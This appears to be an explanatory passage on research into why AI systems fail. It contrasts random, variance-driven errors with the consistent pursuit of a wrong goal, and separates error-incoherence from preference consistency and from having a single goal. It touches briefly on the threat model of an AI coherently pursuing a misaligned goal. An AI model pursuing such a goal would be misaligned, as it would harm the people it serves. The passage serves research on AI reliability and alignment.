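Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, variance came to account for most of their error. Their ability to find the right direction may have improved faster than their reliability in following it. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may often resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging over several attempts and allowing more reasoning both reduced the incoherence, so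 it is not a fixed property of a model.

These experiments varied model capacity, but they measured error-incoherence, which is different from the number of goals a model has. Error-incoherence can rise simply because a model improves. If an agent's success rate on a single software test goes from 50% to 90%, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, meaning that its remaining failures are less predictable.

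Consistent preferences are a different kind of coherence. A researcher could ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. A larger model might choose more consistently on this test but still make more random errors in a long programming task. Evidence that preferences become more consistent with size would therefore not conflict with the results of Hägele and colleagues.

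Neither kind of coherence shows whether a model has one general goal. A model made up of 300 narrow habits would have an error-incoherence of 0 if each habit produced the same mistake every time. It could also rank outcomes consistently if its habits never conflicted on the choices tested. An agent with a single goal but an unreliable planner could have an error-incoherence close to 1.
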